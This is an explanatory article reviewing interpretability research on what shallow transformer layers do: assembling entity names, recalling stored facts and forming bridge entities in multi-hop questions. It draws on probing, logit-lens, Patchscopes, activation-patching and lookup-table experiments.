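# Shallow transformer layers in factual recall and multi-hop reasoning

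## What are shallow layers, stored facts and bridge entities?

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all large language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer revises a set of vectors until the last one predicts the next word. Researchers have long asked whether different layers do different jobs. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely repeated view that the first layers handle syntax and surface patterns, store and recall facts, and work out the unstated middle step of a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the right completion is "Yoko Ono". How well they form this middle step is supposed to affect whether the model answers correctly.

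### Layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights for that token and every earlier one, then takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their hidden states. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's hidden state separately.

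Neither sublayer overwrites the hidden state. Each adds a vector to it, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set out in their notation:

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is a token's hidden state after layer l, aˡ is the output of that layer's attention sublayer, and mˡ is the output of its MLP sublayer. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

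Information moves between positions only through attention, so attention must carry anything that the end of a sentence draws from the word "Imagine". A token receives nothing from the tokens after it. Likewise, each layer takes its input from the layer below, so layer 5 cannot process information that first appears at layer 20 of the same pass.

Shallow layers are roughly the first third of a model's layers, middle layers the second third and deep layers the last. The boundaries vary between papers, and whether a given layer is shallow depends on how many layers the model has. Layer 20 is deep in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, middle in the 48-layer version of GPT-2, and shallow in LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80.

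### Facts and hops

A model stores facts in its weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, and computes its hidden states anew for each prompt. If it completes "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon", the name must come from the weights, since the prompt does not contain it. Recall is the process that brings the fact into the hidden states. If the name first becomes readable at layer 9, layers 1 to 9 may have produced it together, so we can't tell from that layer alone which weights put it there.

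Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of entity, relation and entity, for instance (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat the relation as a function, so that performer(Imagine) = John Lennon. This works only if the relation has a single value or one that is much better known than the rest. (Lennon married twice, so "spouse" needs the second clause.)

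A two-hop question chains two such facts, the first of which supplies the subject of the second:

e₃ = r₂(r₁(e₁))

In the running example, e₁ is Imagine and r₁ is "performer", which gives e₂, John Lennon. Applying r₂, "spouse", to Lennon gives e₃, Yoko Ono. The bridge entity is e₂, which does not appear in the question. Some authors call it a bridging entity or bridging variable. Multi-hop questions have two or more hops.

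Two tokens in the prompt matter more than the others:

The spouse of the performer of **Imagine** **is**

The first is the subject position, the last token of the entity that the question names. By this point the model has processed "The spouse of the performer of", so the hidden state at "Imagine" can in principle draw on the whole description of John Lennon. The second is the last position, where the model predicts its answer. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) use this example and trace where each entity becomes readable at these two positions. The natural hypothesis, called the hop-by-hop account, is that a representation of Lennon forms at the subject position, attention carries it to the last position, and later layers use it to retrieve Ono.

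A model can also get the right answer by a shortcut that skips the bridge entity. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono occur together in a lot of text, so a model that had learned only this association might complete even the nonsensical prompt "The spouse of Imagine is" with her name.

All of this concerns answers that a model gives in a single pass, without first writing out intermediate steps as in chain of thought. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines explicit reasoning as conditioning the answer on steps in natural language, and implicit reasoning as conditioning it on internal states that never appear in the output. The difference is large for two-hop questions. Once a model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the bridge entity is part of its input, and the model only has to answer a one-hop question, which it can process from the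 first layer.

### Tools for reading hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. To look for the bridge entity, one could run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at the subject position after some layer, and train the probe to predict the performer's nationality from it. High accuracy suggests that the information is in the vector, but it may instead reflect what the probe has memorised. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who randomised the labels so that a probe could succeed only by memorising, then subtracted its score on this control task from its score on the real one. The gap tended to be larger for linear probes than for more complex ones. Other studies in the review decoded a good deal of information from untrained models with random weights. Probes also need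 a list of possible answers in advance, which is more practical for nationalities than for the names of all performers.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the model's output step to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, as if no layers remained, to produce a ranking of the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues use it to measure bridge-entity recall. They take the log probability that the lens assigns to the first token of the entity's name, at the end of the phrase describing it. For "the singer of 'Superstition'", that is the first token of "Stevie Wonder". One token identifies a person only crudely, particularly when it is a common first name such as "John". *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) reports a worse problem for studying shallow layers, which is that such projections are substantially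 less accurate in early layers. Failing to find a bridge entity there with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

Their own method, also called Patchscopes, gets the model to describe a hidden state in words. The researcher runs the model on the question and saves one hidden state. A second prompt contains a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, "x". The researcher runs the model on this prompt, replacing the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one, and lets the model continue writing. If the continuation describes John Lennon, the saved state was enough for the model to identify him. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied this to the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, and the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

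Patchscopes can read shallow layers on which the logit lens mostly fails, but the layers after the insertion point still run and can add information of their own. A hidden state that encoded only something like "performer of Imagine" could conceivably become "John Lennon" during the second run. The original question can't provide further help, because only the saved vector is carried over. Patchscopes therefore shows that an entity can be decoded from the state with the help of the remaining layers, but not that the entity was already there.

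### Tools for intervening

Unlike the methods above, activation patching changes the model's computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the first prompt and saves an internal vector, such as the output of one MLP sublayer. They then run the second prompt, overwrite the corresponding vector with the saved one, and check whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the difference between the two landmarks affects the prediction.

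The direction of the copy affects the conclusion. Copying from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying from corrupted into clean tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, because corrupting one component changes nothing if another can produce the answer without it, and restoring one changes nothing if the answer also needs another that is still corrupted. Causal tracing, in its original form, copies from clean into corrupted. It creates the corrupted input by adding random noise to the clean prompt's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and its results are sensitive to the amount of noise.

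Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Even an important component that handles "the answer is a city" will not show up in the Louvre experiment, because the answer to both prompts is a city. Networks also have backup components that become active when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups compensated for about 70% of a disrupted component's effect, making the disrupted component look less important than it was.

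Attention knockout tests whether a prediction depends on information passing between particular tokens by blocking attention between them. Geva and colleagues set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax so that, for example, the last position gives zero weight to the subject tokens. They blocked attention in a window of neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) and measured how far the probability of the predicted answer fell. A large fall means that information the answer depends on was passing directly between those positions at about that depth. It does not show what the information is or where the model first computed it.

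### Readable and used

Information can be read from a model's hidden states even when the model doesn't rely on it. This happens often enough to affect how much of the evidence on bridge entities should be interpreted. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's task depended on it.

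More recent papers give clearer examples. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines models that process strings of nested brackets. The depth of nesting, a measure of distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack (the one that must close next) could all be read from the hidden states. Removing the directions that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket made performance collapse. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe on the language model OLMo-2-1B accurately recovered the ideal running estimate of a hidden variable, but replacing the model's entire hidden state failed to steer its output.

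The error can go the other way too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the same tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little of the count. These tasks are artificial, and one involves images, so they show that the gap exists but not how common it is in factual recall.

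If "John Lennon" can be read from the hidden state at the subject position, the model may be using that information to reach "Yoko Ono", or it may produce it as a by-product and reach the answer by a shortcut. Patching in the hidden state from a question about another song cannot fully separate these possibilities. The song and its performer both change, so if the answer follows the patch, either could be responsible. A convincing experiment has to change the bridge entity while keeping the shortcut fixed.

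### The wording of the claim

Zhu and colleagues present their account as a theory of layer specialisation, in which shallow, intermediate and deep layers act like successive steps of a chain of thought. In their passage on shallow layers, they make four separate claims, each with different support.

1. Shallow layers process local information, syntax and surface patterns. For syntax the survey cites Klein and Nabi (2022), in *miCSE*, a paper on learning sentence embeddings from few examples. For surface patterns it cites Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*.
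2. Shallow layers store and recall factual knowledge. The citations are Skean and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, and Yang and colleagues.
3. Shallow layers resolve bridge entities in multi-hop questions. Here the survey cites Biran and colleagues, Yang and colleagues again, and Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional Reasoning in LLMs*.
4. Success at this step affects the final answer. The survey's phrase is "their ability to establish bridging variables directly influencing the model's reasoning performance". It comes in a summarising sentence with no citation of its own.

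The fourth claim is often repeated in a stronger form, that forming the bridge entity determines whether the model succeeds. "Directly influencing" is a weaker claim but still a causal one, so reading hidden states can't establish it without an intervention. The second claim covers both where a fact is stored and where it becomes readable, which could be different sets of layers.

The same survey also says intermediate layers play "a crucial role in knowledge storage and encoding", and describes their representations as bridging entities that have a causal role in multi-step reasoning. For the reasoning claim, it cites the same paper by Yang and colleagues that it uses to support its second and third claims about shallow layers. Neither the passage on shallow layers nor the one on intermediate layers gives a layer number, so a fact or bridge entity found anywhere in the first two thirds of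 a model would fit one of the two descriptions.

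## What do the shallow layers do with raw text?

The idea that a transformer processes surface form first and meaning later goes back to research on BERT in 2019. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so each hidden state can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. Most current language models are decoders, in which a token receives information only from what comes before it, so results on BERT don't necessarily apply to them.

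### The order of linguistic properties

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick chose eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing). For each task they trained a series of probes on the 24-layer version of BERT. The first probe saw only the input embeddings, the next also saw layer 1, the one after that also saw layer 2, and so on. They credited each layer with the improvement it brought, and averaged the layer numbers using those improvements as weights:

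expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Here Δ(ℓ) is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ. The result was 3.4 for parts of speech, 5.7 for syntactic dependencies, 6.5 for semantic roles (who did what to whom) and 9.5 for coreference.

These averages are less precise than they look. The input embeddings alone scored about 88 out of 100 on parts of speech, and using every layer raised the score to about 97, so the layers added only about 9 points. When Tenney and colleagues let a probe weigh all the layers, its weights centred on about layer 12 for parts of speech and layer 16 for coreference. The order is the same, but both properties are now placed in the middle of the model. A property can become readable in a shallow layer and still be easier to read in a later one.

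Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, in *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, probed the 12-layer version with ten sentence-level tasks. Surface properties such as sentence length were easiest to read from the shallow layers, syntactic properties from the middle layers and semantic properties from the layers towards the end. They also clustered phrases by their hidden states and compared the clusters with phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.19 at layer 12. The two papers find the same order, but Tenney's expected layer places syntax in the shallow layers, while Jawahar's probes place it in the middle.

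In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both papers and concluded that the separation into surface, syntactic and semantic layers lacked conclusive support. Their own probe also accounted for token position, training round and random seed, and they found stronger regularities in these than in layer depth.

*Echoes of BERT* (Li and Subramani, 2025) is the most direct re-test on modern decoders. It probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, and found the same broad order: syntax early, meaning and entities in the middle, discourse later. The more detailed results fit the claim less well. A linear probe could read a word's dictionary form best in early layers, but could read its inflection, such as tense or number, at every depth. So syntax becomes available early but is not confined to the shallow layers. These probes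 show what can be read from the layers, but not whether the models use it.

### The patterns that activate MLP units

Probes test for properties that a researcher has picked in advance. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues started instead from the units inside the MLP sublayers, which they treated as keys that match patterns in the text. They sampled ten units from each layer of a 16-layer decoder trained on Wikipedia, 160 of about 65,000 in total, and collected the 25 text prefixes that activated each unit most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of a unit's prefixes and labeled each pattern shallow or semantic.

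The annotators found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where a unit's prefixes often ended in the same word. One unit in layer 1, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns dominated from layer 10 onward, where a unit might respond to text about television shows that had no word in common. Deleting the last word of a prefix also reduced activation more in the shallower layers than in the deeper ones.

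This experiment supports the claim about surface patterns better than probing does, because it concerns what activates the model's own components. But surface patterns dominate through layer 9 of 16, which includes the shallow third of the model and most of the middle third. The experiment also covers only one small model.

### Assembling a name

Between single words and facts lies the problem of names. "Diana, Princess of Wales" takes up at least five tokens. In a decoder, the hidden state at "Wales" is the first that can represent the whole name. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, reproduce a readout of this token that Ghandeharioun and colleagues made with Patchscopes, in the shallow layers of the 40-layer Vicuna 13B:

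| Layer | Description that the model wrote | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort | Princess of Wales, loosely |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles | The whole name |

This takes six layers because the tokens are difficult to combine, not because they are far apart; a single attention sublayer can reach all five. "Wales" has to be interpreted as part of a title rather than as a country before "Diana" can identify one of the several women who have held that title. The layer numbers are approximate and may be too low, because later layers can help a Patchscopes readout.

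In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson, Wallace and Bau found signs of the same process using another method. They trained probes to predict the current and preceding tokens from hidden states in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, this information faded quickly in the early layers, as if one unit had replaced the separate pieces.

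So shallow layers do assemble names. It is harder to tell from readouts whether this uses much of their capacity, but several groups have in effect tested that by changing the architecture.

### Engram: a lookup table for short phrases

Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University argue that a standard transformer wastes its early layers on rebuilding what amounts to a static table of names and stock phrases. Their module, Engram, supplies such a table directly. If they are right, this should free the early layers for other work, with an effect similar to making the model deeper.

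1. It merges tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple", into one ID. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. At each position it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, counting the current one. Eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas, turn each of these sequences into row numbers. Different phrases sometimes share a row, but they are unlikely to collide under all eight functions.
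3. It reads the sixteen rows from tables learned during training and joins them into one vector, e. The cost of this step barely depends on the size of the tables.
4. It computes a gate α between 0 and 1 from the current hidden state h:

   α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

Here W_K is a learned matrix, d is the length of the hidden state, norm rescales a vector and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the entry doesn't fit the context, α tends towards zero.
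5. It multiplies a transformed copy of e by α, mixes in the corresponding outputs from a few positions back, and adds the result to the hidden state before the layer's attention sublayer.

In the main experiment, the module is at layers 2 and 15 of the 30-layer model. It wouldn't be useful at the very bottom, because h must contain some context before the gate can detect whether an entry fits.

Engram would only partly solve the Diana example. If each word is one token, the three-token key at "Wales" covers "Princess of Wales" but not "Diana", which has to come through attention or the mixing in step 5. The table could replace most of the computation behind the first four rows of the readout, but the model would still have to identify the person.

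The comparison model is a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each MLP sublayer consists of many small networks, called experts, and only a few run for each token. Cheng and colleagues built the other model by removing 17 of the 72 selectable experts per layer and using the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter table. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

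| Benchmark | Content | MoE | Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts about entities | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |

(The abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4, which is the difference on a corrected version of the test, MMLU-Redux.)

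The phrase table improves scores most on reasoning puzzles and least on PopQA and TriviaQA, the two benchmarks here that depend most directly on recall, even though such a table might be expected to help most with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues take the reasoning gains as a sign that the table frees layers for harder computations. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit a table that improves how the model processes prompts more generally.

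### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also ran the trained model with the table's output set to zero. The model kept only 29% (on TriviaQA) to 44% of its original score on factual benchmarks, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The model always trained with its table, so the other layers were never trained to work without it. At 29%, its TriviaQA score would be about 15, far below the 48.8 of the baseline, which never had a table and evidently stored the same sort of facts elsewhere. The result also doesn't show whether the table stores facts or helps the model recognise the entities they are about. If the table turns "Princess of Wales" into a usable representation and later MLP sublayers supply her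 husband's name, removing the table would prevent the right answer just as much as if the table stored the name itself.

The test also does not isolate the shallow layers, because it disabled the modules at layers 2 and 15 together. Disabling only the one at layer 2 would have been more informative.

There is some evidence about which phrases the table handles. The gate opened at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". However, this model has eight gates per token, and Cheng and colleagues displayed those that best matched recognisable phrases, after finding that some of the others followed no interpretable pattern.

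### Is the model effectively deeper?

The main evidence for greater effective depth comes from two measurements. Cheng and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the prediction after each layer with the model's final prediction. The difference was smaller in the Engram models, especially in the early layers. They then used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which rates two sets of hidden states as similar if the same pairs of inputs are close together in both. When they compared hidden states at the last tokens of named entities, Engram's layer 5 was most similar to about layer 12 of the baseline.

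Neither measurement shows that reasoning has moved to an earlier layer. After "the Milky", the next token is almost certainly "Way", so a table that supplies this at layer 2 brings the early prediction close to the final one without any reasoning. In the CKA comparison, a vector can resemble one from a deeper layer because the table has put similar information into it, whether or not the remaining layers use the freed capacity for anything new. A smaller problem is that the comparison finds a layer's matching depth by averaging the positions of the five most similar baseline layers. Layer 1 has no layers below it, so even a model compared with itself would probably score about 3 there. This inflates the shift in the lowest layers, but it can't explain a jump from 5 to 12.

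*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia et al., 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Lngram builds its lookup keys from hidden states instead of tokens. It reduces each hidden state to four-bit strings and looks up sequences of two or three strings. In a 24-layer model with 2 billion parameters, the CKA shift was two to three layers in the middle of the network, much smaller than Engram's. Zheng and colleagues then removed one layer and retrained the model. With 23 layers and the table, it averaged 52.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the 24-layer baseline and 52.9% for the full Lngram model.

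So a lookup table can make up for a missing layer, at least on average. The shorter model scored below the baseline on MMLU and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The MMLU difference means little, because all the MMLU scores are within about two points of the 25% expected from guessing. The experiment didn't include a 23-layer model without a table, so we don't know how much removing a layer affects the scores. The table could also improve the scores for some other reason, without doing what the missing layer did.

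*Beyond N-gram* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also describes its design, X-GRAM, as a possible gain in effective depth. X-GRAM looks up single tokens, gives common ones more room in the table, and combines neighbouring entries afterwards. The paper measures how similar each layer's hidden state is to the first layer's, and finds that deep states stay more similar to it with X-GRAM. Cheng and colleagues, however, base their argument on shallow states that resemble deep ones. It is hard to see how both results could be signs of extra depth. High similarity to the first layer suggests only that information about the tokens themselves persists for longer.

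### Does it matter where the table goes?

If the table helps by sparing shallow layers the work of assembly, it should help most near the bottom, before that work is done. Cheng and colleagues tested this by placing a single module at different layers of a smaller, 12-layer model. Loss, the training measure of prediction error, was 1.808 without a table and lowest, at 1.770, with the table at layer 2. It was higher with the table at layer 1 or at deeper layers. Chen and colleagues found a similar but looser tendency when they confined X-GRAM to one of layers 0 to 9. Every position beat the baseline, and the earlier ones tended to give higher accuracy.

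The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, got a different result. They kept the table's size fixed and placed it at one layer at a time, testing seven positions from layer 1 to layer 25, which they class as deep. Loss was 1.585 without a table and between 1.541 and 1.544 with one. Layers 1, 2 and 25 tied for the lowest loss. Averaged over nine benchmarks, layer 2 scored 47.9%, layer 25 scored 47.4% and layer 4 scored 46.9%, with no steady decline from shallow to deep. The final model has its table at layer 2, but the team gives a practical reason for this: the computer can fetch the entries from slower memory while layer 1 is running.

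This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from relieving the shallow layers of work. It isn't decisive, because the whole model trains together with its table. If the table supplies a phrase at layer 25, the layers below may learn to stop assembling that phrase and do something else. But then the table's position is weak evidence of which layers it relieves, so the Engram sweep is weak evidence too.

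The benchmark gains are also less certain than the Engram results suggest. When the Qwen Team replaced experts with table entries and kept the total size constant, loss was lowest with 25% of the parameters in the table, close to the optimum that Cheng and colleagues report. But MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.7, BBH fell from 65.7 to 65.5 and MATH rose from 46.0 to 46.6, and the Qwen Team saw no clear improvement overall. Adding a table to an unchanged model did help. Larger tables kept lowering the loss, but most benchmarks stopped improving, and MATH fell from 37.4 with the smallest table to 35.3 with the largest.

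Training length may explain part of the disagreement. The Qwen experiments used 300 training tokens per active parameter and the main Engram experiment about 70, so the Qwen baseline had more chance to learn common phrases by itself. Lngram's results are consistent with this, as its average gain was 1.4 points after 35 billion tokens and 0.4 points after 140 billion, although the two sets of benchmarks differed slightly. In the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, Engram beat a plain 0.73-billion-parameter model by 0.9 to 3.0 points, depending on table size, but with two of the three table sizes it scored slightly below a plain 1.15-billion-parameter model.

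A module with no learned table raises a further doubt about what these tables contribute. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) averages a trained model's own input embeddings over the last two and the last three tokens. It adds the result to the hidden state in a few layers, wherever the result and the hidden state point in a similar direction. Across six models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, the average over ten benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points. The module stores no new facts and, accordingly, PopQA scores barely changed. Some of the largest gains were on GPQA-Diamond, a small set of difficult science questions where scores varied by up to about three points between runs, so those gains are less certain. If the other gains are real, adding information about the most recent tokens helps by itself, and learned tables may owe part of their benefit to that.

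### No test on two-hop questions

None of these papers measures how well a model chains two facts from its weights. The nearest result is on a task that Cheng and colleagues label multi-hop variable tracking, where Engram scored 87.2 and the baseline scored 77.0 when the two models had equal loss before long-context training. The model has to follow a chain of assignments, such as "A is 5, B equals A, C equals B", and every link is in the prompt. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", the model must recall both Lennon and Ono from its weights, and better access to a long prompt doesn't help with that.

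The larger gains on BBH and similar benchmarks don't show whether a table helps a model combine two recalled facts, because those tasks mix many skills and the papers don't report results for such questions separately. A suitable experiment would use two-hop questions whose individual facts can be recalled by both models, with and without a table. It would then test whether the model with the table forms the bridge entity in an earlier layer and answers more of the questions in a single pass.

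## How does a model recall a stored fact, and in which layers?

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must recall a fact as well as assemble a name. Much of the research on where such facts come from focuses on the MLP sublayers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

### The MLP sublayer as a memory

An MLP sublayer multiplies the hidden state by one weight matrix, applies a simple function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the outcome by another matrix. In the key-value account by Geva, Schuster and colleagues, each unit has a value as well as a key. The value is the vector that the unit contributes when its key matches. They leave out the bias terms. With a bias on each unit, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the formula is:

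MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ + bᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the hidden state, kᵢ, bᵢ and vᵢ are the key, bias and value of unit i, and f is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The better a unit's key matches the hidden state, the more of its value the sublayer adds.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, illustrates this with Michael Jordan. To put numbers on his example, suppose that a hidden state has five entries, which stand for "Michael", "Jordan", "Jackson", "basketball" and "music". At the token "Jordan", attention has already brought in "Michael" from the token before, so x = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The sublayer has two units:

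| Unit | Key | Bias | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | (0, 0, 0, 2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) |

Unit 1 computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and unit 2 computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The output is one copy of the first value and none of the second, so adding it to x gives (1, 1, 0, 2, 0). "Basketball" was not in the input and came entirely from the weights. Without the bias, the country Jordan would also activate unit 1.

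In real models, a fact need not have its own unit. These models represent far more properties than they have units, so one property corresponds to a direction across many entries. Geva, Schuster and colleagues found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in each layer of their 16-layer model. In at least 68% of cases, the word that a sublayer's total output favoured most was not the top word for any single unit's value.

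They also tested whether a unit's value predicted the next word in the text that most strongly activated its key. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. They suggest that values in the shallow layers may still hold useful information in a form that the model's output step can't decode.

In principle, one MLP sublayer can store a set of facts without error. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an idealised model in which every subject, relation and answer has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. The input is the subject's vector plus the relation's. For each pair of subject and answer, one unit's key is the sum of the subject's vector and those of every relation that connects the two, and its value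 is the answer's vector. The unit for the input subject and the right answer matches both parts of the input, giving 2, which the sublayer squares to get 4. Units that match only the subject or only the relation contribute 1 each, so every wrong answer totals only 2.

This construction is an inefficient way to store facts, since it needs about three million units for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers. But any layer that receives both the subject and the relation at one position could do the lookup. In a real prompt, the subject and relation start out at different positions, so the model has to bring them together.

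### From the subject to the answer

Geva and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on factual recall, studied how this happens in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28). They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. In "Beats Music is owned by", the hidden state at "Music" can't contain the relation, because "owned by" comes later. The account they arrived at has three steps:

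1. At the subject position, MLP sublayers add many attributes of the subject, whatever the prompt will go on to ask.
2. Attention brings the relation to the last position.
3. Attention at the last position uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's hidden state.

To measure the build-up of attributes, the study applied the logit lens at the subject position and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. It then counted how many of them, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose with depth to nearly 50%. The same measurement on the average of the subject's input embeddings gave 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

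They then zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLP sublayers at the subject position in GPT-2 XL and measured the share of top tokens at layer 40 that were related to the subject. Removing early MLP outputs cut this share by about 88%, whereas removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. However, the measure counts related words even if they are not correct facts about the subject. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

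Geva and colleagues traced how information about the relation and the subject reaches the last position by blocking that position's attention to each. Blocking the relation words lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The effect of blocking the relation peaked in shallower layers than the effect of blocking the subject. Part of the drop in probability is an artefact, because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt lowers the probability whatever that token is. When they left the first token unblocked, the largest drop for the subject was 40% instead of 60%, but the relation's effect still peaked in shallower layers than the subject's.

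Some prompts name the relation before the subject, such as "The performer of Imagine is". In these prompts, the model may well have used the relation earlier, at the subject position, but information about the subject still moved to the last position in the same range of layers.

Geva and colleagues tested the extraction step by checking whether the top-ranked token in an attention sublayer's output matched the model's final answer. It did in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP sublayers at the last position. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so attention was selecting it rather than just copying the most prominent token. When they gave attention the subject's hidden states from early layers instead of the current ones, the extraction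 rate fell by up to 50%, so extraction appears to depend on what the layers in between add.

The account doesn't cover every prompt. For almost a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts, no attention sublayer produced the answer as its top token. Some of these answers came from MLP sublayers at the last position, and others may have built up over several layers without being the top token in any one of them.

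### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had located much the same site with causal tracing. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, giving the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings reduced this to 8.5%. They then restored one clean hidden state at a time and measured how much of the lost probability each one recovered.

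At the subject position, the effect was largest at layer 15, where restoring the hidden state recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed. (An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would put the gain at about 6.5 points.)

Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention sublayer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten consecutive ones at a time. At the subject position, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, when the window was centred on layer 17, and attention outputs recovered 1.6 points. At the last position, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around layer 32. This fits the later account by Geva and colleagues, but a ten-layer window covers a fifth of the model, so these results can't show which layer holds a given fact.

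In an experiment that is more informative about shallow layers, Meng and colleagues restored a clean hidden state but froze the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. So a clean shallow state helps mainly because later MLP sublayers process it. If the lowest layers had already recalled the fact, freezing those later sublayers should have mattered much less.

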